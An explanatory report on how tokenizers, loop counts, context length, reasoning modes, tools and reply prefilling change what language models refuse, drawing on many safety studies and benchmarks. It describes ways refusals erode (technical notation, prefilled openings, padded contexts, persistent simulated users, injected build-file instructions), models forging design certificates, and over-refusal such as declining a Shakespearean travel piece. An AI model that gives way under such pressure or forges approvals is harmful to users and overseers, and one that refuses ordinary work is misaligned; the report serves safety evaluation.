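# Unintended safety effects of capability decisions in language models: how tokenization, context length, reasoning modes and tools change what models refuse

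## What is an unintended safety gain, and why can it disappear unnoticed?

An unintended safety gain is a reduction in harm from an AI system, or an improvement in people's ability to oversee it, that results from a decision its developers made for another purpose, such as capability or cost. This report covers large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece and can now also run software, browse the web and operate computers for their users. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but how often a model declines also depends on choices made without safety in mind, such as how much text it can take in at once or whether it reasons in writing before it answers. Changing such a choice may remove the protection it provided, and the usual tests may not detect the loss.

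### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, and the tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge but usually little tendency to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested successive released versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 60 harmful requests. The pretrained version refused almost none of them, while the four later versions refused nearly all. Developers can also introduce safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models pretrained with regular safety reflections. Attacks on these models succeeded 2.92% or 1.01% of the time, depending on the variant, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary baseline.

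Language models normally learn to respond safely through safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developers give a reasoning model each sensitive prompt with the relevant written policy. They record its reasoning and answer, discard unsafe answers, and train the new model to reproduce the rest without showing it the policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the new model writes its own answers, and two scoring models rate each one from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is h × s, so a fully unsafe answer gets zero, however helpful it is. Earlier training rewarded correct refusals. The newer scheme also rewards partial, harmless answers, which matters for measurement because a model can now respond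 safely without refusing.

Users interact with a larger system built around the trained weights, which are the numbers set by training. This system includes the tokenizer and the context window, the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. A large window doesn't guarantee competence across its whole span. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats it purely as an input limit, because retrieval and reasoning can each fail at shorter lengths. Many systems offer a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, often with an adjustable effort level. A tool interface lets the model act through function calls, a browser or a graphical desktop. The company running the service may also block some requests itself, and careful studies such as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) exclude those blocks when they count a model's own refusals.

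### What a refusal rate leaves out

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines in a given test. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. SafeLM, a model examined in *Beyond Safe Data*, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because it judged the style inappropriate, and would not design a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products. A refusal rate on harmful requests does not measure this kind of failure. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts and found that versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike. Version 4.7 refused dual-use prompts at the same rate as the earlier versions, but the gap between correct and mistaken refusals shrank by about 65%.

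Harmful completion, in which the model carries a harmful task through to a result, needs its own measure because a model can fail to complete a harmful request without refusing it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, when given harmful requests directly, explicitly refused 46.0% of them and gave successful harmful answers to only 2.7%. Roughly half of the requests therefore ended in neither an explicit refusal nor a successful harmful answer. DrugAgent, a science agent built on the same model, refused just 8.7%, yet its harmful success rate was 1.3%. The agent was no more dangerous than the bare model on this test, although its refusal rate alone would make it look far more so.

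*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, measures harm and refusal separately. It contains 110 handwritten, openly malicious tasks, ten in each of eleven categories that include fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four variants, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. In one task, the user wants the agent to find a passport forger and place an order by email. The tools are simulated, so no order reaches anyone. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order. The harm score comes from checks, mostly written by hand, that award full or partial credit. A separate judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refuse only after making several tool calls.

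Every harmful task in AgentHarm has a harmless version on the same topic. For the forger task, the harmless version is a request to report a lost passport to a consulate. If a model also fails the harmless version, its failure on the harmful one is not evidence of good values or good training. The simulated tools make the tasks easier than real crime, so a high score is only a proxy for danger.

Among 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of requests and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and had a harm score of 13.5%. Some later models do much better. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *SABER* and recorded unsafe rates of 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.1% for GPT-5.4.

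### Design dependencies

A design dependency is a safety property that changes when a design choice changes, though the request stays the same. For refusals it has a simple measure. Fix a set of harmful requests, let d and d′ be two configurations of a system, and let R be the refusal rate on that set. The dependency is the difference

R(d) − R(d′).

A positive value means that moving from d to d′ costs refusals, and a negative value means that the move adds some.

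The clearest cases are those in which the weights do not change. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied models that pass their internal state through the same block of weights several times, each pass being a loop. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops, and fewer loops require less computation. The table gives their results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model whose developers trained it with four loops.

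| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Real help with harmful requests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |

With d at four loops and d′ at two, the dependency is 0.873 − 0.705, or about 17 percentage points. At two loops, the model keeps 89% of its maths accuracy but helps with harmful requests 5.3 times as often. An operator who halved the loops to save money and then checked only the maths would see a modest loss of quality. The bottom row is less reliable because the safety figures count only coherent answers, and at one loop just 98 of the 260 answers to harmful requests were coherent. It is also not established that refusal always declines faster than ability. At one loop, the difference between the two losses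 was statistically clear in only one of the three models for which Azizi and colleagues computed it.

An experimenter can change context length, reasoning mode or tools, like the loop count, without changing the model's weights. Changing the tokenizer requires more training, because the weights include a learned entry for every token in the vocabulary and the model has yet to learn entries for the new tokens. Training can itself alter refusal, so any safety effect of the tokenizer is hard to isolate. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three training methods to three models and found that the method itself, apart from the data, changes how a model computes a refusal internally.

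Because R is an average, the difference can also be near zero even when individual answers change. Serving software often processes several users' requests together in a batch, which can slightly change the arithmetic behind each answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, estimated after a manual check that batch conditions changed only about 0.16% of outcomes in three small models. But in a wider comparison of 15 models, 159 answers moved from compliance to refusal and 81 moved the other way. The average would show a slight improvement even though 81 requests were no longer refused. Comparing configurations request by request reveals these losses.

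### Where unintended gains come from

Some protection exists only because the model cannot yet do the harmful thing well. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this protection by inability. In that study, language models proposed engineering designs, and one danger was a forged certificate, meaning approval for a design that had not earned it. Under the weakest form of checking, larger models forged certificates, but Llama 3.1 8B forged none because it never got as far as issuing a verdict. Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar in AgentHarm's logs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o on the harmful tasks partly because it invented parameters for its tools and called them all at once even when one depended on another's output.

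Risk assessments can also rely on a model's inability. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and thought it unlikely that Claude Opus 4 was doing significant misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests had missed. One of its reasons was the model's limited capabilities. That was a sensible reason for Opus 4, but it does not apply to a more capable successor.

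Other gains are side effects of how the model computes, as in the loop experiment. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state to distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop as after four. The shallow model therefore still had the information but lacked the later computation that turns it into a refusal. Operators who ran all four loops for quality also got that computation. Azizi and colleagues removed much of this dependence on depth by doing safety training at randomly chosen depths. With this training, a second model, Huginn-0125, gave harmful help at most 4.0% of the time at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19.4% under standard training.

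Reasoning modes can have a comparable effect. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using tasks whose danger was visible only on the screen. Across the open-weight and flagship configurations, agents carried out the harmful action in 70.9–91.6% of cases without reasoning and in 17.5–51.9% with it. They completed 91.8–99.6% of the matched harmless tasks, which rules out inability as the explanation. A written reasoning trace may also let people see what a model is about to do, which can improve oversight even where refusals stay the same.

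The remaining source of unintended safety gains is the interface. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared how four models protect a user at risk when the request arrives through a programming interface, a chat product or a voice product. None of the thirty responses through the programming interface included safety confirmation, a protective behaviour that all four models showed in at least one of the products. Medical directives were almost universal in the programming interface and the chat product, but every model gave them less often by voice. An evaluator who tested only the chat product would credit the model with protection that comes partly from the product.

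None of these sources guarantees a good side effect. Cutting loops for efficiency removed refusals, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure to tools alone lowered refusals in all eight models tested.

### How a loss can leave the refusal rate unchanged

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful tasks. The model refuses 90, attempts the other 10 and fails at 8 of them, so it completes 2. The developer then upgrades the model to make it better at long tasks in general. The upgraded model still refuses 90 but fails at only 1 of the other 10, so it completes 9. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the model completes 4.5 times as many harmful tasks.

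The arithmetic is worth writing out. Let c be the share of unrefused tasks that the model completes, and assume that a refused task does no harm. Then the rate of harmful completion is

H = (1 − R) × c.

In the example R stays at 0.90 while c rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and H goes from 0.02 to 0.09. A developer who reports R alone has left out the factor that capability work is meant to raise. (The assumption about refused tasks is a little generous, given that some agents refuse only after they have begun to act.)

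Real systems have come close to this. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that act on the physical world, and no model refused anything in any setting. For OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the share of episodes that ended in an unsafe state was 72% at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. Because R was zero at all three settings, a refusal test would not have distinguished them. This result contrasts with the *SEAM* figures, in which reasoning was associated with less harm. Together, they suggest that extra computation can help a model notice a danger or finish a dangerous task.

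A change of model version can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues gave 13 models 716 coding tasks in which the user's request was reasonable but the project itself contained the danger, such as a malicious instruction in a build file or a warning in the documentation. DeepSeek-V3 was incapable of a safe and useful result in 26.1% of runs, including needless refusals. For its successor, V3.2, the figure was 13.8%. Among the remaining runs, the share with a safety violation rose from 72.4% to 79.6%, or from about 54% to 69% of all runs. On AgentHarm, an older benchmark, both versions had an unsafe rate of 11.9%, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no change. The two versions differ in more than competence, so this is not a controlled test of whether inability kept the earlier model safer.

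Greater capability may reduce accidental harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that more capable agents caused accidental damage on fewer tasks, but this is only a correlation because the models also differed in training data and safety training. Even the frontier model in that study did damage in 5 of 32 runs on a task that it completed correctly in the other 27. When the user wants the harm, greater competence does not have this benefit.

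The engineering idea behind this is older than chat models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A machine-learning system mixes its inputs and settings together, so no part can improve in isolation. In one of their examples, a model had adapted to a faulty input signal, so correcting the fault disrupted the model.

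Refusal similarly depends on how a model's parts interact. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved blocks of weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training, and found that adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts. The software around the model also affects safety. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of a model with a harness, the program that runs it as an agent, and found that the safety of even the model with the lowest attack success rate changed with the harness.

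A safety result therefore applies to one configuration. Some proposed safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) already account for this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code for shipped products, and ties the central safety claim to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the developer has to repeat the evaluation, and until then the agent may propose code edits but not merge them.

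## How does the way text is split into tokens affect what a model refuses?

The tokenizer is the first part of the system to act on a request. It converts the user's text into a list of numbered tokens, and the model receives those numbers instead of letters. The tokenizer's direct effect on refusals is largely unmeasured, but experiments with unusual splits of the same text, and with the first tokens of a reply, show where such an effect could come from.

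### One word, several splits

A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word like "cat", but its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, so the word could also reach the model as "c" and "at", as "ca" and "t", or as three separate letters. A string of n characters can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because it can be cut or not at each of the n − 1 gaps between characters. For a ten-letter word, that is 512 ways, minus any that need a piece missing from the vocabulary.

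Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the set of valid splits of a string x as

T(x) = {t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x},

where V* contains every possible sequence of tokens and decode joins a sequence back into text. A model that responded only to the text would behave in nearly the same way for every member of T(x). Nothing in ordinary training guarantees this. Because each token has its own learned entry, the model has to pick up from its data that "c" followed by "at" means the same animal as "cat".

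Many current models use byte-pair encoding, in which developers break a large body of text into bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so it always splits a given word between spaces the same way. Researchers call this standard split canonical, and models are trained almost entirely on canonical splits.

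### How well models cope with unusual splits

Models can keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its ordinary performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every character was its own token, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models that scored higher on ordinary text also lost less, which suggests that stronger models cope better, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

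This tolerance is itself a side effect, since no developer had to train for unusual splits to get it. Zheng and colleagues traced it to instruction tuning, the supervised training that turns a base model (one that has had only pretraining) into an assistant. Base models could often identify what an oddly split request was about, but they continued it in broken spelling, with words such as "haviin" and "hoome". Models probably treat the unusual split as a misspelling. A base model continues the text in the same style, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to treat the request and the reply as separate turns, so it can answer with normal spelling.

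The tolerance is less dependable outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. When they split the text at random, Gemma-3-12B lost on average 9.9% of its ordinary performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They conclude that the tolerance is not simply a by-product of a stronger model, and their figures support this, since Gemma scored best on ordinary text but lost more than Qwen when every character became a token (20.9% against 16.1%). The earlier link between strength and tolerance may hold for English but not in general.

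Researchers have also found, so far only in English, that when text is split into tokens in unusual ways, a model's safety training carries over less well than its ability to understand the text. A developer who changes how text is split and then checks only accuracy could miss a loss of safety.

Developers sometimes make such changes to save computation, by pruning a vocabulary, or to serve a new language better, by replacing the tokenizer. The model then receives familiar text in unfamiliar pieces. A different split can also improve results without retraining. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left. An operator could reasonably adopt that for an accounting product. The benchmarks measured only ability, so it is unknown whether the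 change would affect any refusals.

Fine-tuning models on text split into tokens in several ways is a partial remedy. Ghosh and Jyothi found that it made models less sensitive to how text is split, even in other languages when the training text was all English. However, they measured understanding, and better understanding does not necessarily lead to refusals.

### Requests that early models could not read

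Early chat models had a cruder protection against harmful requests written in an encoding or in a language with little text online. They handled widely used languages well but often could not follow these requests, so their answers were likely to be garbled, off the subject or too poor to use. This protection disappeared as the models' language skills improved.

The formula for harmful completion, H = (1 − R) × c, shows how much such a barrier could hide. Suppose that a model refuses only 40% of harmful requests in some rare language, but can give a usable answer to just 5% of the rest. H is then 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. Now suppose a later version understands the language well and c rises to 80%. With the same refusal rate, H becomes 48%. To hold H at 3%, the developer would have to raise the refusal rate from 40% to more than 96%. (These numbers are invented, but the direction is not in doubt,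 because developers improve rare languages precisely in order to raise c on harmless requests.)

The tokenizer is part of this history. Multilingual tokenizers divide a fixed vocabulary unevenly, and languages with less training text get fewer tokens of their own, so their words are split into more fragments. Qwen3-8B's tokenizer already splits ordinary text in Tamil, Bengali and several other languages into close to one token per character. Giving these languages a larger share of the vocabulary makes a model cheaper to run and probably more competent in them. It may also remove some of what remains of the old barrier, which is a reason to test refusals in those languages after the change rather than assume the English result applies.

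For many languages the barrier is already gone, even in small models that anyone can download. Gemma-3-12B averaged 87.4% on a reading-comprehension benchmark across the 27 languages in Ghosh and Jyothi's study. That average excludes Tamil, Bengali and seven other languages, so it shows little about the rarest cases.

Frontier models now have a related weakness with text they can understand. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally complied with equivalent requests in technical notation. In one case it identified the drug in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance. An early model probably could not have followed the notation. Opus 4.6 could, but its refusal training sometimes failed to carry over from plain English.

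Language also still affects the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports from the system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.7, that it declined 0.28% of harmless requests overall but only 0.05% of those in English. Both rates are very low, but an English-only test would understate over-refusal in other languages.

### The first tokens of a reply

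The tokens that a model writes matter as much as the ones it reads. Each token of a reply depends on everything before it. If x is the request, c the opening of the reply and y the rest, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

The first factor is how likely the model is to begin in a certain way, and the second is how it goes on from there. After an apology, a refusal is much the likeliest continuation. Safety training can therefore do a good deal of its work by changing only the first factor, and earlier research cited by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that its changes do tend to concentrate in the first few tokens. (Whether a reasoning model has settled on refusal before it starts to reason is a related question, which the section on reasoning modes takes up.)

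Language models can refuse harmful requests before any safety training. In a 2024 study, three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. One possible cause is that the pretraining data included ChatGPT transcripts with refusals. This can't fully explain the result, because one of the base models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Some base models rarely refuse, such as the pretrained OLMo 2 1B that Labunets tested, which refused almost nothing. Base models' refusal rates also vary with small changes in the prompt, so the 48% figure is evidence that they can refuse, but not a stable estimate of how often they do.

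Wang and colleagues showed how much a model's reply depends on its opening. They gave Olmo-3-7B, another base model, the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They supplied the first tokens of each reply and let the model write the rest, without changing its weights. Two of the openings used the word "Okay" and differed only in the spacing and punctuation before it.

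| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay", version A | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |
| "Okay", version B | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The apology is of little use because it makes the model refuse nearly everything. The two versions of "Okay" look almost the same to a person, but the model receives them as different token sequences that were used differently in its training data. Switching from A to B more than doubles refusals of unsafe requests and roughly halves refusals of safe ones.

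It also changes the answers that are not refusals. The automatic grader marked 69% of them as harmful under version A, but only 1% under version B. If only the refusal rate had changed, about 12.5% of all responses to unsafe requests would still have been harmful (0.181 × 0.69), but the measured figure was 0.2%. The grader also labels answers as harmful when they merely begin to comply or repeat the request, but that cannot account for a difference this large.

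Wang and colleagues found version B while looking for openings that improve a base model's reasoning, not its safety. It raised the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 42% to 78%. In the later stages of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. To test whether this explained the improvement, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those data and retrained the model, after which "Chicken" became an effective opening for maths. On unsafe requests, version B similarly leads to a longer reply in which the model considers what the user is asking before it answers.

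Version B is therefore a clear case of an unintended safety gain, but the gain is narrow. The same opening made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, also base models, refuse fewer unsafe requests, so a developer who adopted it there because it helped Olmo would have made those models less safe. Even in Olmo, "Okay" was not among the 20 most likely openings on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to search for safety-related openings, so the benefit appears mainly when someone supplies the opening.

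### Who may write the opening

For some years, developers who used Claude through its programming interface could supply the start of a reply, a practice called prefilling. A developer who wanted structured data, for instance, could begin the reply with an opening bracket so that the model went straight to the list. Prefilling also gave the user control over the first tokens of the reply, where safety training is concentrated.

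Anthropic removed this option in Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card says it is "no longer available to end users" and describes it as more powerful than placing complete, invented replies earlier in a conversation, a technique the auditors still tested. Neither that discussion nor the notice to developers, which recommends replacements such as a setting for structured output, gives a reason for the removal. The restriction seems to have continued. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported that Opus 4.7 returned the same error when reached through the data platform Databricks.

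Without a stated reason, we cannot know whether prefilling was removed for safety or to simplify the interface, with the safety benefit as a side effect. If the aim was simplicity, a later team could restore prefilling for convenience without realising that it affected refusals. The removal also protects only models used through the service, since anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still choose how its replies begin.

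### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7, a widely used model, had an updated tokenizer that "improves how the model processes text" but produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input, depending on the content. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 1.46 times as many for the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. As far as he could tell, no earlier Claude model had changed the tokenizer.

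Nobody appears to have published a measurement of refusals before and after the tokenizer change. Anthropic's announcement discusses the tokenizer in terms of token use and cost, and Mowshowitz's account of the system card mentions no such test. The available comparisons are between whole models. Needless refusals fell from 0.71% in Opus 4.6 to 0.28% in Opus 4.7, and Anthropic judged the two models similar in overall safety. It found Opus 4.7 better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, but modestly weaker at avoiding overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances.

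None of these differences can be attributed to the tokenizer, because too much else changed in the same release. Opus 4.7 reasons more at high effort levels and takes instructions more literally. During training, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it also added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests. In about 700 exchanges on ambiguous subjects, Opus 4.7 was also more willing than Opus 4.6 to accept users' stated reasons for asking. Any of these changes could raise or lower a refusal rate, and two of them could cancel each other out.

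Isolating the tokenizer's effect on refusals would require two models that differ only in their tokenizers, which is hard to arrange. If both train on the same text, the one with the finer tokenizer processes more tokens and uses more computation, but if both train on the same number of tokens, it sees less text. An easier experiment would keep one model's weights fixed and vary only how the text is split, as Zheng and colleagues did to study ability. That would show how sensitive the model's refusals are to unfamiliar splits, but Opus 4.7 was trained on its new tokenizer, so the new splits are familiar to it.

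A tokenizer that splits text into more tokens makes the same conversation take up more of the context window. If text takes 1.35 times as many tokens, a window of fixed size holds only 74% as much text. Any refusal that depends on context length could therefore change with the tokenizer, even if the way text is split had no other effect on refusals.

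## Do models refuse more or less as the context gets longer?

As the context grows, some models refuse more harmful requests, some refuse fewer and some hardly change. The effect also depends on what fills the context, for example a long document or a long argument with a user.

### Why length could matter

Most safety training uses short exchanges. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, note that most procedures train a model on single harmful prompts and score each reply in isolation. A model can therefore learn to refuse a request at the start of a conversation without learning to refuse it after a hundred pages of other text. Researchers have also done little safety testing with long inputs. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) described safety in long-input tasks as under-explored when they introduced LongSafety, a benchmark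 for such tasks.

An operator usually puts its rules at the start of the context, so each later message moves them further from the point where the model has to apply them and makes them a smaller part of what it reads. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports, from 4,416 trials across 12 models and six conversation lengths, that this reduces compliance with prohibitions more than compliance with requirements. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that obeying a requirement leaves examples in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves none. In the two models also tested with padding of equal length, the content of the added text, rather than its length, accounted for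 62–100% of the effect.

A model that gives in early in a conversation can become more likely to give in again, just as the opening words of a reply shape the rest. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the strength of this effect by having Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. Older models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor, and the tested models treated those replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%, although all three had scored at least 97% on single messages that showed clear risk. A newer model can evidently resist most of the influence of earlier replies, but its single-message score gives little idea of whether it will.

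### Harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens

The most direct test of context length is a December 2025 study of agents. The researchers took tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of simulated harmful tasks, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after each task. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use, so that failures would come from the padding rather than poor planning.

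The padding was one of four kinds: random tokens, passages from fiction, text related to the task, or other tasks. The related text came from Wikipedia articles and textbooks, such as an article on propaganda for a disinformation task. The other tasks included both harmful and harmless ones, and the model was told to ignore them.

The effect of longer padding on refusals varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with the longest padding. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, went from about 80% to about 10%, but the paper's abstract and main text describe the size of this fall differently, so the direction is more certain than the figures. GPT-5 kept a high refusal rate, though the researchers tested it only up to 150,000 tokens because it could not handle 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%.

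Adding 200,000 tokens of padding to the context lowered Grok's refusal rate by about 70 percentage points and raised GPT-4.1-nano's by about 35.

Longer contexts also raised the share of refusals that came only after the agent had begun making tool calls, especially for Grok. By then, a real agent might already have run a search or sent a message.

These results may not carry over directly to real products. The padding was simpler than the code and tool logs that fill an agent's context, and the researchers reached the models through commercial services whose own filters may have added refusals. They matched the random padding to the model's own tokenizer only for DeepSeek, so a nominal 200,000 tokens may have been a different length for Grok.

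### Refusal or breakdown?

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose by 35 percentage points with padding, but some of this apparent safety gain may reflect confusion rather than safety training. The model's score on harmless tasks fell by about half over the same range of padding, so it was also becoming less able to do the tasks at all. A model that can no longer identify the user's request may apologise and stop, and a judge that looks for refusals will count the apology as one.

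A developer can test whether padding makes a model refuse only harmful tasks more often, or tasks in general, by padding the harmless version of each task in the same way. If the model also refuses the harmless versions more often, the padding is making it decline tasks in general.

The share of harmful tasks that Grok did not refuse grew 4.5 times, from about 20% to about 90%. If the model had stayed as capable, the formula H = (1 − R) × c would predict 4.5 times as many harmful completions. But its performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so c was probably very low by the time refusals fell to 10%. This inability may have limited the number of harmful tasks it completed. Making the next version competent at 200,000 tokens, an obvious goal for a model with a long context window, would remove this protection unless refusals recovered as well.

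Refusals can rise steeply with context length even when the questions are harmless. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of generated facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, up to the limit of each model's context window. Some of the test questions contained a false premise that a good answer would correct. The table shows the share of these questions that three of the models declined to answer.

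| Context length (tokens) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| 16,000 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 64,000 | 70.4% | 31.7% | 0.4% |
| 128,000 | 89.6% | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| 256,000 | not tested | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| 512,000 | not tested | 78.8% | 25.0% |

The size of a model's context window alone predicts little about how often it declines questions. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both accept a million tokens, but at 512,000 Sonnet declined about three times as many questions as Gemini. Failure to find the facts doesn't fully explain the refusals either. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku answered at least 98% of ordinary questions about the text correctly but declined 70% of questions with a false premise. A developer who tested only whether the model could find facts would conclude that it was working normally.

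Eliav's results also show how refusals can inflate a model's score. Across 5,760 questions about facts that the text did not contain, no model invented an answer. But a model that declined every question would also score perfectly on that test, as it would on a test made up only of harmful requests.

Most models respond safely to plainly stated harmful requests at moderate context lengths. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each placed word for word inside other text, as a control in a larger experiment. On average, the models responded safely 100% of the time with no padding, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%, caused more than half of the average drop, while four models stayed at 100% at every length.

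Those lengths are below the 100,000 tokens at which the padded agents deteriorated badly, so the two studies don't conflict. Fu and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so a model that overlooked the request would have scored as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the four models with perfect scores, and 64,000 tokens is also the length at which Eliav found that it declined most questions with a false premise. Its score may reflect sound judgement about harm, a general readiness to decline, or both.

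### Long conversations under pressure

Context can also grow through a user's arguments rather than padding. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe replies.

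| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss came within the first six replies. Six replies normally fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the cause.

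The accumulated history is a better explanation. As the long conversations went on, the simulated user's messages generally became safer, but the model's replies became less safe. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this, because a follow-up that looks harmless on its own can still pursue the original request. The study tested only two requests, so the percentages could be quite different for other subjects.

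### How companies measure safety in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

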